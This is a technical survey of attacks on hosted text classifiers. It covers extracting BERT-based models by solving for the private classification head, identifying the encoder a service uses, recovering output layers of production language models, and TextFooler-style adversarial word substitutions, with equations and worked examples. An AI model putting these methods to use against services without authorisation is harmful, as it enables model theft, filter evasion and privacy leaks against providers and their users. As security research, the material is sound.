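# Black-box and gray-box attacks on hosted text classifiers, and how they transfer between different model architectures

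## What a hosted text classifier reveals and what an attacker may know

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive or negative for reviews, or politics or sport for news stories. Many companies run a classifier on their own machines and rent out access to it. The customer sends a text over the network, usually pays per text, and gets back a prediction. A service of this kind, whether it classifies texts or translates them, is called a hosted text API (application programming interface, the agreed form in which one program sends requests to another).

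Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, list the reasons a provider has for hiding its model: it cost money to train, anyone who has it can more easily construct inputs that fool it, and its parameters may reveal private information about the texts it was trained on. An API hides the model but has to return its outputs, since customers pay for those. Someone who sends enough texts can therefore collect a set of examples, each pairing a text with the hidden model's answer. How useful those examples are to an attacker depends a good deal on how the provider built the service.

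### How a BERT-based service is built

Providers typically build a text classifier from a model that someone else has trained and published. The usual example is BERT, which Google released in 2018, and *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps. BERT learned from a large body of unlabelled text by predicting masked words. The result is an encoder, which turns a sequence of words into vectors (lists of numbers), each of which depends on the whole sequence. The vector that represents the text as a whole is its embedding. The provider adds a classification head, often a single layer, that turns the embedding into one score per category. The head starts with random weights and the encoder with the published ones. In the last stage, called fine-tuning, the provider trains both on its own labelled examples in small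 steps, so the encoder changes only a little from its published state.

The arithmetic of the head is short. Write $g(x)$ for the embedding of a text $x$. The head computes

$$z = A\,g(x) + b, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $A$ holds one row of weights per category and $b$ one constant per category. The raw scores $z$ are the logits, and the second formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Logits of 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.12. In the base size of BERT an embedding has 768 numbers, so a head for two categories consists of 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 numbers. Those numbers, together with whatever fine-tuning changed in the encoder, are the only private part of the model. Anyone can download the rest. A provider can also freeze the encoder and train the head alone, in which case the 1,538 numbers are the whole secret.

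In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank what a service may return from least to most informative: the top category alone, the top category with its score, the scores of the best few categories, the scores of all categories, and the raw logits. The top category alone is called a hard label, and the full list of probabilities is called a soft label. If there are only two categories, the top category and its score reveal as much as the full list, because the two probabilities sum to one. Some services return text instead. A translation service returns a sentence, and in one of the tasks that Krishna and colleagues studied, the answer is a span of words from a passage that the customer supplied.

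### White-box, gray-box, black-box

Researchers call the hidden model the victim. An attacker often trains a stand-in for it, called a surrogate, and works on that. Many papers call the surrogate an extracted, imitation or substitute model. Training or computing such a copy from the victim's answers is called model extraction.

Researchers usually classify attackers by how much they know about the victim system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a set of definitions, and the current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Under these definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and may be able to send queries. Gray-box covers everything between.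 For example, a gray-box attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, have the parameters but not the training data, have data distributed like the training data, or know the feature representation, which is the form into which the system converts an input before it classifies it. For a BERT classifier, that representation is the embedding.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues use the term similarly. Their attacker can query the service and holds the public encoder, and they call this grey-box because the encoder lets the attacker approximate the embedding of any text. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, start both the victim and the surrogate from the same public BERT in their main experiments, but describe the victim as a black-box API. Krishna and colleagues also call their victim a black-box API, though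 their attacker fine-tunes the public BERT too. Both groups are referring to the interface, which returns only answers. Under NIST's definitions, though, their attackers are gray-box. The difference matters because, before the first query, the surrogate already has nearly all the weights the victim started from.

Elsewhere, the term "gray-box" depends on what the attacker can read out of the model. *Diff Mining* (2026), which concerns methods for finding out what fine-tuning changed in a language model, calls a method gray-box if it needs the model's probabilities for the next word and black-box if it needs only generated text. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) instead counts logits and confidence scores as black-box access, which becomes gray-box when the attacker can read vectors from inside the model. NIST also classes attacks that use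 confidence scores as black-box, but as a separate kind from those that use only the final label. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025), Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues call an attacker black-box if they can only query a public API and observe its outputs, and gray-box if they know part of the architecture or something about the training process.

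Readers can therefore infer little about what an attacker knows from whether a paper calls the attack black-box or gray-box. An attacker who sees a classifier's probabilities and knows nothing else can be called either, depending on the paper, and so can an attacker who has downloaded the victim's encoder.

### The questions under the labels

In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that the term "black-box" covered attackers with very different capabilities. They reclassified the attacks along four axes: whether the attacker can query the victim before sending the final input, what the API returns, how closely the attacker's data resemble the victim's training data, and how much data the attacker has. They treated the availability of a pretrained model as only a sub-axis, but it is probably the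 most important question for services built on BERT.

An attacker who knows the victim's architecture knows the shape of the network, say twelve layers and embeddings of 768 numbers. Knowing the encoder means having the actual weights from which the victim started. For a well-known public model, an attacker who knows the architecture can usually get the weights too, since anyone who learns that a service runs on BERT-base can download BERT-base. If the provider trained its own encoder in a common shape, the attacker can build a network of the same shape but has to fill it with other weights. An attacker who has the starting weights can compute the victim's embedding of any text exactly if the provider kept the encoder frozen, but only approximately if the provider fine-tuned it, which is why Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues treat the two cases as separate scenarios.

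Providers do not always announce which model they run, but the information tends to get out. *AESOP* (2026), a study of attacks that overload chains of models, argues that architecture often leaks through response times, deployment documents or fingerprinting of the model. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a more systematic method, in which the attacker trains a separate model to predict a victim's architecture from its answers to chosen queries. An attacker without such clues has to guess, and a wrong guess produces an architecture mismatch, where the surrogate and victim differ in family, in size, or in how they split text into tokens (the word pieces that a model processes). He and colleagues tested a size mismatch by pairing BERT-base with BERT-large.

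Attackers also differ in how much they know about the victim's training data. In a comparison by He and colleagues, one attacker has the victim's own training texts without their labels, and another has different texts, either product reviews or news articles. They consider the second closer to practice because providers tend to train on in-house data. Krishna and colleagues assume an attacker who knows even less, with no training data and only sentences from Wikipedia or random strings of words. Jagielski and colleagues generally assume that an attacker understands the task as well as the victim's designer did. That seems right for a sentiment service, since anyone can collect reviews, but more doubtful for a classifier of insurance claims, for example.

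A provider has the most direct control over the form of the answers. Krishna and colleagues saw only a minimal loss of accuracy in their copies when they switched from soft to hard labels, though hard labels seem to carry much less information. Other features of an interface can also leak what the answers omit. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) cites 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues on language-model APIs that let customers make chosen words more or less likely. Carlini's team recovered hidden logits through binary search, adjusting this bias and watching when the output changed. *Label Forensics* (2025) has the strictest setting for text. Its investigator, who wants to find out what a classifier's labels mean, gets only hard labels, has no details of the architecture, and must phrase every query as a natural sentence. The investigator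 does have an open language model to write the sentences and a dictionary-like hierarchy of words to guide them.

The last factor is the query budget, the number of inputs the attacker can send. Suya and colleagues say it depends on rate limits, cost, and the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion. The Google price that He and colleagues used for their estimates was a dollar per thousand answers. They measure budgets in multiples of the size of the victim's training set, as do Krishna and colleagues, so "1x" means 67,349 sentences for one sentiment task and 520,000 reviews for another. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues base their small budget on the length of the embedding, which makes it 1,536 queries for BERT-base. A "small" budget in one paper can therefore be forty times a "small" budget in another.

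These answers vary independently, so attackers cannot be ranked on a single scale of strength. We cannot tell in advance whether an attacker with the right encoder and a thousand hard labels is better off than one with the wrong encoder and half a million soft labels. Comparing the success rates of two attacks can also be misleading if their assumptions differ. Suya and colleagues showed that some claimed improvements in attacks on image classifiers did not hold up once the older attack received the same resources as the newer one.

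### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want to copy the service, make it err, or learn about the data used to build it. Jagielski and colleagues call copying theft, and it saves the thief the cost of collecting data and designing the model. They imagine a competitor who launches the same service at a lower price.

An attacker who wants the service to make mistakes looks for adversarial examples. In text, these are passages changed slightly, for instance by a typo or a synonym, so that the model misclassifies them but a human reads them the same way. A spammer could use them to get past a filter. He et al. suggest that a rival company might also collect a service's mistakes and advertise them.

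Attackers who want to learn about the training data most often use membership inference, trying to tell whether a given text was among the victim's training examples. This can be harmful in itself if, for example, the texts are records of patients with a rare disease.

Copying the model also serves the other two aims, because an attacker can study a good surrogate with any white-box method. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive reconnaissance. NIST instead classifies model extraction as a privacy attack, alongside membership inference, and lists disruption of the service as a separate goal.

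### Accuracy, agreement and transfer

How good a copy is depends on which of these aims it serves. Accuracy is the share of inputs that a model labels correctly. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of inputs on which surrogate and victim give the same label, right or wrong. If $s$ is the surrogate, $v$ the victim and $y$ the true label of a text $x$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[s(x) = y], \qquad \text{agreement} = \Pr[s(x) = v(x)].$$

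Suppose a victim classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly as positive or negative, and a surrogate labels 88 correctly. If they share only 2 errors, the victim errs alone on 8 reviews and the surrogate errs alone on 10, so they disagree on 18 and agreement is 82%. If the surrogate instead repeats all 10 of the victim's errors and adds 2 of its own, its accuracy is still 88% but agreement is 98%. The second surrogate is no better for a thief who wants a working product, but it is more useful to an attacker who wants to find the victim's mistakes.

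Agreement also depends on the inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained image classifiers on identical data with different random seeds, and these agreed on about 93% of ordinary test images but only 67% of adversarial ones. Two models that agree on most clean reviews may therefore still disagree on many altered ones. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same answer as the victim on every possible input. This is the most an attacker can recover from answers alone, because models with different internals can give identical outputs. For example, reordering the neurons within a layer need not change any output.

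The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the victim. It measures how well the surrogate stands in for the victim. If 20 of 50 examples succeed, the rate is 40%. The victim might also misclassify the original versions of some of those 20 texts, so a careful experimenter removes such texts first. The rate also needs a baseline. The base transfer rate is measured between two copies of the same model that differ only in their random starting weights. If it is 60%, the other differences between surrogate and victim account for a loss of 20 percentage points.

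### The main studies by what their attacker knew

The table lists the assumptions of the main extraction studies, with one image study for comparison and *Label Forensics* as the strictest case. The last column gives each paper's own description of the access.

| Study and setting | Knowledge of the model | Inputs the attacker has | What comes back | Queries | Authors' term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
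| Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, frozen encoder | The victim's exact encoder | Texts from the task, or random strings | Log probabilities | 513 to 1,536 | Grey-box |
| Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, fine-tuned encoder | The encoder as it was before fine-tuning | Wikipedia sentences | Log probabilities | 1,024 to 39,270 | Grey-box |
| Krishna and colleagues | Both sides fine-tune the public BERT | Random words or Wikipedia sentences | Probabilities, or the top label only | Mostly 0.1 to 10 times the training set | Black-box |
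| He and colleagues, main experiments | Both sides start from the public BERT | The victim's training texts without labels, or other reviews and news | Probabilities | 0.1 to 5 times the training set | Black-box |
| He and colleagues, mismatch test | BERT, but in the wrong size | News articles | Probabilities | Equal to the training set | Black-box |
| Jagielski and colleagues, image classifier | None used; the attacker picks a network | Public images without labels | Probabilities, for all categories or the top five | About 130,000 or 1.3 million | Oracle access |
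| *Label Forensics* | None | Sentences from an open language model, word lists | The top label only | Natural sentences only | Black-box, hard-label |

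## Theory: computing the private layer when the encoder is public

An attacker who has the victim's exact encoder does not need to train a surrogate. Only the classification head is private, and because it is a linear layer, the attacker can solve for its weights after seeing enough of its inputs and outputs. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues developed this attack for BERT-style classifiers in 2021, and its core takes 20 lines of code.

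### Solving for the head

Write $y$ for the embedding $g(x)$ of a text, a vector of $n$ numbers, so that the victim returns

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ay + b)$$

Suppose for a moment that the service returned the raw logits $z = Ay + b$. The logit of class $i$ is

$$z_i = a_{i1}y_1 + a_{i2}y_2 + \dots + a_{in}y_n + b_i.$$

The attacker can compute every $y_j$ by running the public encoder on their own machine, and the service returns $z_i$. The unknowns are the weights $a_{i1}$ to $a_{in}$ and the constant $b_i$. Each query gives one linear equation in these $n + 1$ unknowns, so $n + 1$ queries are enough if the equations are linearly independent. The same query also gives an equation for every other class, so the number of queries does not grow with the number of classes.

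Earlier algebraic attacks found column $i$ of $A$ by raising the layer's $i$-th input by one and measuring how the output changed. Doing this to a text classifier would require writing a text whose embedding differs from another text's in exactly one of 768 numbers, which amounts to running BERT backwards. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed that the attacker only needs to know the embeddings, not choose them. If the embeddings are random, a new one has probability zero of landing in the flat space through the earlier ones, just as a random point in a room will not lie exactly on the plane through three given points. The proof assumes uniformly random embeddings, which real ones are not, so the claim also had to be tested by experiment. Rounding errors also make the computed weights inaccurate when some equations nearly repeat others, so in practice the attacker collects more than $n +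 1$ outputs and takes the least-squares solution, the weights with the smallest total squared error.

Services return probabilities, though, and softmax destroys some information. If the same constant is added to every logit, it cancels and the probabilities stay as they were. It follows that nobody can recover $A$ and $b$ themselves from the outputs. Adding one and the same row of numbers to every row of $A$ shifts all the logits of a text equally, and no answer will ever show it. Differences between classes do survive. With class 1 as the reference and $a_i$ for row $i$ of $A$,

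$$\log p_i - \log p_1 = (a_i - a_1)\cdot y + (b_i - b_1).$$

The attacker subtracts the log probability of class 1 from all the others. This cancels the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is the same for every class, and leaves linear equations. The attacker then sets the first row and first constant of their own head to zero and solves for the rest. The resulting head has different weights from the victim's but gives the same probabilities on every text. In a two-class BERT-base service, the probabilities depend on the 1,538 private numbers only through 769 differences between them.

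Here is the calculation for an imaginary encoder that turns each text into two numbers. Three texts have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the service rates them positive with probabilities 0.924, 0.378 and 0.818. The log probability of "positive" minus that of "negative" is then 2.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Writing $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the differences in weights and $c$ for the difference in constants, the attacker has

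$$w_1 + c = 2.5, \qquad w_2 + c = -0.5, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + c = 1.5.$$

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives $c = 0.5$, so $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. For a new text with the embedding (2, 1), the attacker computes 2 × 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.971 for "positive", without querying the service. The victim's real head might have weights (3, 0) and constant 1.5 for "positive" and weights (1, 1) and constant 1 for "negative", or it might have weights (2, −1) and constant 0.5 for "positive" and zeros for "negative", since both heads give exactly these answers.

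The method depends on what the service returns. With two classes, the top label and its score are enough, but with three or more, the attacker also needs the other scores. If the service returns only a label, the attacker learns only whether a logit difference is above or below zero. That gives an inequality instead of an equation, so the attacker can no longer solve a simple linear system.

### Frozen and fine-tuned victims

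Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the algebra on two public tasks. In SST-2, the classifier labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In MNLI, it decides which of three relations holds between two sentences, for example whether the second contradicts the first. They built victim models on BERT-base and on a smaller BERT with four layers and embeddings of 512 numbers. They also varied the encoder's learning rate (the size of its training steps) from zero, which freezes the encoder, up to the rate used for the head. The attacker's copy was always the unmodified public BERT with the computed head on top.

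| Task and victim | Encoder | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Agreement of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | Frozen | 769 | 75% | 100% |
| SST-2, BERT-small | Frozen | 513 | 70% | 100% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | Frozen | 1,536 | 43% | 100% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | Frozen | 1,024 | 45% | 100% |
| SST-2, BERT-base | Fine-tuned | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| SST-2, BERT-small | Fine-tuned | 1,821 | 87% | 79% |
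| MNLI, BERT-base | Fine-tuned | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | Fine-tuned | 3,584 | 77% | 44% |

With a frozen encoder the copies were perfect. On SST-2 the attack needed exactly $n + 1$ queries, as the theory predicts, and at the Google price that He and colleagues used, 769 answers cost 77 cents. On MNLI it took $2n$, probably because of rounding error. (The published table has 1,024 queries for BERT-base on MNLI and 1,536 for BERT-small. It also gives both as twice the embedding length, so the two figures have evidently changed places.)

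These frozen victims are bad classifiers. On MNLI, where guessing gets a third of the answers right, they reached 43% and 45%. A perfect copy of such a model is not worth much, and a provider who wants good accuracy has good reason to fine-tune. The frozen case still deserves attention. The team trained the heads for only three passes over the data in very small steps, so a frozen-encoder service could well do better. Some providers also can't fine-tune, because a company that rents its encoder usually has no access to the weights. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes suppliers that rent out an encoder through an API, so that customers can train a small model on the embeddings at little cost. An attacker can rent the same encoder.

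Fine-tuning makes the equations inexact because the attacker has only approximate embeddings to put into them. On SST-2 the copy still agreed with BERT-base on 83% of inputs, about ten points below what learned copying achieves with 67,349 queries. On MNLI it agreed on only 44%, where two models guessing at random among the three classes would agree on a third. Using more than about $2n$ queries helped little, as expected if the error comes from the embeddings. The copy is probably also limited by being a linear head on the public BERT. When the same team trained such heads on the true labels, they got 75% accuracy on SST-2 and 43% on MNLI, so perhaps no head on those embeddings could imitate a fine-tuned victim much better.

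Between the two extremes, agreement fell and the victim's accuracy rose as the learning rate increased. Fine-tuning thus improves the classifier and weakens this attack.

The choice of queries mattered too. With 1,536 film-review sentences as queries, the copy of the fine-tuned BERT-base agreed with its victim on 81% of reviews and 89% of random strings. With 1,536 random strings, it agreed on 90% of random strings but only 63% of reviews. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues conclude that queries from the task give similar agreement on both kinds of input. That is fair for SST-2 but not for BERT-base on MNLI, where agreement was 41% on real sentence pairs and 21% on random ones. Even so, they are right that a provider would struggle to distinguish a paying customer from an attacker who sends 1,536 ordinary reviews.

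### The hybrid attack

For fine-tuned victims, the attacker can combine the algebra with learned copying. The attacker first fine-tunes the public encoder and a fresh head on the victim's probabilities, which should bring the surrogate's embeddings closer to the victim's. The attacker then discards the surrogate's head, embeds the same texts with the surrogate's encoder, and solves the linear system for a new head, which needs no further queries. This second step can help because training penalizes large weights, pulling them towards zero, while the least-squares solution only matches the differences in log probability.

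The test covered 18 victims, one for each combination of six encoders (BERT in two sizes, DistilBERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) and three tasks (SST-2, MNLI and AG News, which sorts news stories by topic). The attacker always knew which encoder the victim used and sent it sentences from Wikipedia. The moderate budget was a tenth the size of the victim's training set, or 6,734 queries for SST-2, 12,000 for AG News and 39,270 for MNLI.

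At that budget, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues count the hybrid copy as more accurate than the learned one in 17 of 18 cases, all except BERT-base on MNLI. One of the 17, RoBERTa on SST-2, is a tie at 91.4% in their published figures, so 16 is the safer count. For agreement they count 15 of 18, including the same tie. The largest gain is for DistilBERT on MNLI, where accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.3% and agreement from 65.4% to 69.4%. The median gain in accuracy is 0.3 points, which could be noise on any one victim. Sixteen gains against one loss are harder to attribute to chance, so the effect looks real and modest.

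With only $2n$ queries, the learned copy was more accurate than the hybrid in 10 cases and less accurate in 7, with one tie. Some of the differences were large. The hybrid step raised the ALBERT copy's accuracy on SST-2 from 76.3% to 82.6%, but lowered the RoBERTa copy's accuracy on AG News from 90.1% to 81.1%. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues suggest that an encoder trained on so few answers is still too far from the victim's for the algebra to help. The six MNLI comparisons give little evidence either way, because with 1,024 or 1,536 queries every copy scored between 32% and 38%, close to guessing.

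MNLI stayed hard for one encoder, ALBERT, even at 39,270 queries. Both kinds of ALBERT copy scored about 41%, while the victim scored 85%. Nobody has explained this gap, and nobody seems to have repeated the hybrid attack on newer encoders.

### Why a generative model leaks its width and a small classifier does not

A generative language model also ends in a linear layer followed by softmax, but it chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary rather than a few classes, which changes what an outsider can compute. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the output layers of commercial models without knowing anything about the layers below. They call one part of their method quite similar to the 2021 attack, but their attacker has no embeddings to put into the equations.

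Let $h$ be the width of the model's last hidden vector and $l$ the size of its vocabulary. One version of Meta's LLaMA has $h$ = 4,096 and $l$ = 32,000. The output layer is a matrix $W$ with $l$ rows and $h$ columns, so each answer is a list of $l$ logits formed as a weighted sum of the same $h$ columns. If the width were 2 and the vocabulary 5, each answer would have five numbers, but once two answers were independent, every further answer would be a weighted sum of those two. The attacker therefore sends many random prompts, stacks the logits in a table and counts the independent answers, which stop increasing at $h$. Rounding errors obscure this limit in practice, so Carlini and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which shows how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for the sharp drop that marks $h$.

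This gave the right width to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the nominal 768, because the model's hidden vectors occupy only about 757 dimensions. Similarly, an attacker solving for a classification head might be unable to determine a few weights, but those weights would not affect the output for any text.

Commercial services did not return full logits, but they did return the log probabilities of the top five tokens and let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. The attacker adds a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushes them into the top five with a fixed reference token, then calculates each token's difference from the reference. The unknown denominator cancels, as in the classifier attack. With OpenAI's permission, the team recovered the whole output matrices of the models ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048)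 for about $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish, and estimated that recovering the full matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

For a topic classifier with four classes on BERT-base, each answer has only four numbers, so even ten thousand answers can include at most four independent ones. The same count would therefore give the attacker 4, the number of classes they already knew, whether the encoder had 768 hidden dimensions or 1,024. Carlini and colleagues note that the attack works only because the hidden dimension is smaller than the output dimension. A classifier on BERT-base would reveal its width only if it returned scores for more than 768 categories. A service that sorts products into thousands of categories might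 qualify, but a sentiment or spam filter does not.

This protects less than it may seem to, because the width of BERT-base is in its documentation, whereas the width of a generative model's hidden vectors was a secret. An attacker who recovers the generative model's $W$ gets it only up to an unknown change of coordinates and cannot compute the hidden vector for a new prompt, so they cannot predict the model's next answer. An attacker with a public frozen encoder learns nothing about its width from the answers, but ends up with a working copy of the classifier.

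Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the count one layer deeper, because the layers below are nonlinear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues for a more basic obstacle, which is that many different lower layers produce identical outputs. In a toy model with hidden vectors of 64 numbers, whose inputs filled only 8 of those dimensions, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix (87.5%) could change without altering any output. Adding a pair of neurons that cancelled each other also left the outputs unchanged. The percentage depends on how few dimensions the toy's inputs fill, so it is not an estimate for BERT. But in BERT too, a model's answers can determine a hidden layer's behavior only on the inputs that reach it. The problem is severe for a fine-tuned encoder with a two-class head, since each answer amounts to a single number.

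### Finding out which encoder a service uses

The algebra assumes that the attacker knows which public encoder to download, but a provider could keep this secret. Fu and colleagues tested whether secrecy helps against an attacker who sees only labels and has a list of candidate encoders.

For each candidate encoder, the attacker takes 20 short phrases, each an adjective and a noun, and searches for gibberish strings whose embeddings under that encoder are close to the phrase's. The search builds 16-character strings one character at a time, keeping the closest strings at each step, and yields 20 strings per phrase. The attacker then sends the phrases and the gibberish to the service. If the service uses this encoder, its classification head receives nearly the same embedding for a phrase and its gibberish, so the two should often get the same label. Under any other encoder, the two embeddings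 have no particular similarity. The attacker names a candidate only if its phrases and gibberish get the same label clearly more often than those of the other candidates.

The team built 24 text services from six encoders and four datasets, always with the encoder frozen. The attack identified the correct encoder in 14 and gave no answer in the other ten. It found BERT-base on three of the four datasets. For instance, on a dataset of questions sorted by type, the strings made for BERT-base matched 64% of the time and those made for the other candidates at most 35%. The published scores suggest that the threshold was strict. In eight of the ten cases without an answer, the true encoder had the highest match rate. An attacker who always took the top candidate would have been right in 22 of 24 cases, but would also have named a candidate when the true encoder was missing from the list.

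The team estimates that the search costs at most $400 per candidate if the attacker has to rent the candidate encoder. An attacker who has downloaded the encoder pays only for computing. The strings work against any service built on that encoder. The attacker sends the service 400 strings per candidate plus the 20 phrases, or 2,420 queries for six candidates.

The algebra implies that an attacker who gets probabilities may have an easier way to identify the encoder. They can collect 1,000 answers, solve for the head under each candidate encoder, and check which solution predicts the next fifty answers. If the encoder is frozen and the head has a single layer, the right candidate should predict them almost exactly. Fu's team did not try this, and it would not have worked directly on their services, whose heads had three layers.

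This evidence is weakest for fine-tuned encoders. The nearest test, *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021), was on image classifiers and also used paired inputs and only the top labels. With frozen layers, the attack identified the public base model behind all 126 classifiers, and 50 pairs of images per candidate were enough. Accuracy tended to fall as more layers were fine-tuned, most of all for networks with batch normalisation, which stores running averages of the data and updates them during fine-tuning. BERT doesn't use batch normalisation, so a fine-tuned text encoder might be easier to recognise than those image models, but that is an untested guess.

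Results from generative models give the guess some support. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), a black-box study of whether one model derives from another, starts from the observation that a fine-tuned model's output distribution often stays close to its parent's. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) compare models on multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently gets wrong in an unusual way. On 40 such questions, a fine-tuned descendant of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39, and an unrelated model did so on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, including models that their makers had adapted in various ways, the method identified 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. The method does not transfer directly to BERT classifiers, because the public BERT has no classification head and so gives no answers that the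 attacker could compare with the service's. Matching embeddings, as Fu and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

Knowing the encoder helps even an attacker who never solves for the head. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that adversarial images built from the public encoder alone fooled image classifiers nearly as well as white-box attacks did. Hiding which encoder a classifier uses therefore offers some protection, but attackers seem able to identify a frozen text encoder within a few thousand queries.

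### Exact recovery without a public encoder

A separate line of research, mostly by cryptographers, tries to compute a network's weights from chosen inputs when no part of the network is public. Many of the attacks target networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The attacker looks for inputs at which one unit is just switching on. The slope of the output changes there, and measuring the change reveals that unit's weights. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues listed reasons these attacks had not worked on production language models. Those models take tokens as inputs, use other activation functions, contain components such as attention that the attacks could not handle, are far larger, and return numbers of limited precision. Work in 2026 has overcome some of these obstacles.

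Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker knows the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, drop this assumption for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition and in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image. The weight vectors that existing attacks recover are zero everywhere except on the patch. If a vector is nonzero on a 5 × 5 square, the network uses 5 × 5 patches, and the distances between squares show how far the patch moves at each step. The team used this to recover the architecture of every network they tested, from raw outputs and from hard labels, with only a few extra queries. The method needs ReLU units, 64-bit arithmetic and the freedom to send any real-valued input. A text service offers none of these, and BERT uses a different activation function.

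*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that an attacker can also recover a single head of attention, the component that lets each word's vector draw on the others. According to *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), this takes on the order of $d^2$ queries for vectors of length $d$, or roughly 590,000 for BERT's 768, up to a constant factor. The single-head result extends to several heads only if they work in separate subspaces that the attacker knows. BERT-base has twelve heads in each layer, and nothing forces them into separate subspaces.

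*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) copies the gated feed-forward layers of newer language models. On high-precision versions of layers from Qwen, Llama and Gemma, the copies had median errors below 1%. In the arithmetic models normally use, errors stayed below 5%, but no copy matched every stored weight. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) goes furthest, recovering the effective parameters of one complete block, including both attention and feed-forward layers, from the output at the last position.

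BERT-base has twelve such blocks, and a customer can send it only text, so they cannot directly choose the vectors that reach a given layer. When the encoder is public, the attacker does not need to choose the vectors that reach the head, because they can compute them. They cannot compute the vectors that reach a block in the middle of a fine-tuned encoder. Shi and Fu, whose attacker queries the block directly, describe recovering an internal block's responses from a model's final outputs as an unsolved problem.

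## Controlled experiments: finding errors by querying the victim directly

An attacker who only wants a classifier to make mistakes can take a text that it classifies correctly, change a few words, send the result, and use the answer to decide what to change next. This requires no encoder, training data or surrogate, so it is strictly black-box. Most of the basic experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and the researchers mainly attacked classifiers they could run themselves.

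### Attacks guided by scores

When the victim returns probabilities, most attacks follow the same routine. The attacker removes each word in turn and notes how far the probability of the correct label falls, which estimates how much the victim relies on that word. They then try substitutes for the most important word, keep the one that lowers the probability most, and repeat with the next most important word until the predicted label changes.

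The standard example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). If $p_y(x)$ is the victim's probability for the correct label $y$ of a text $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word, the importance of that word is

$$I_i = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Suppose a victim rates "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" as positive with probability 0.96. If the probability drops to 0.70 without "riveting" and to 0.90 without "romantic", the two words score 0.26 and 0.06, and the attack starts with "riveting". (If a deletion already flips the label, the rise in the new label's probability counts too.)

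For each important word, TextFooler collects up to 50 near-synonyms from a public set of word vectors. It drops those that have a different part of speech and those that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a public model that turns sentences into vectors. The attacker does this on their own machine and sends only the remaining candidates to the victim. If any of them flip the label, TextFooler picks the one among those that keeps the sentence closest to the original.

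The table gives the results on BERT for 1,000 test texts per dataset. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDB and Yelp contain whole reviews, and SNLI contains sentence pairs like those in MNLI. The success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack causes BERT to misclassify, and it can be calculated from the two accuracies.

| Dataset | Words per text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
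|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 96% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

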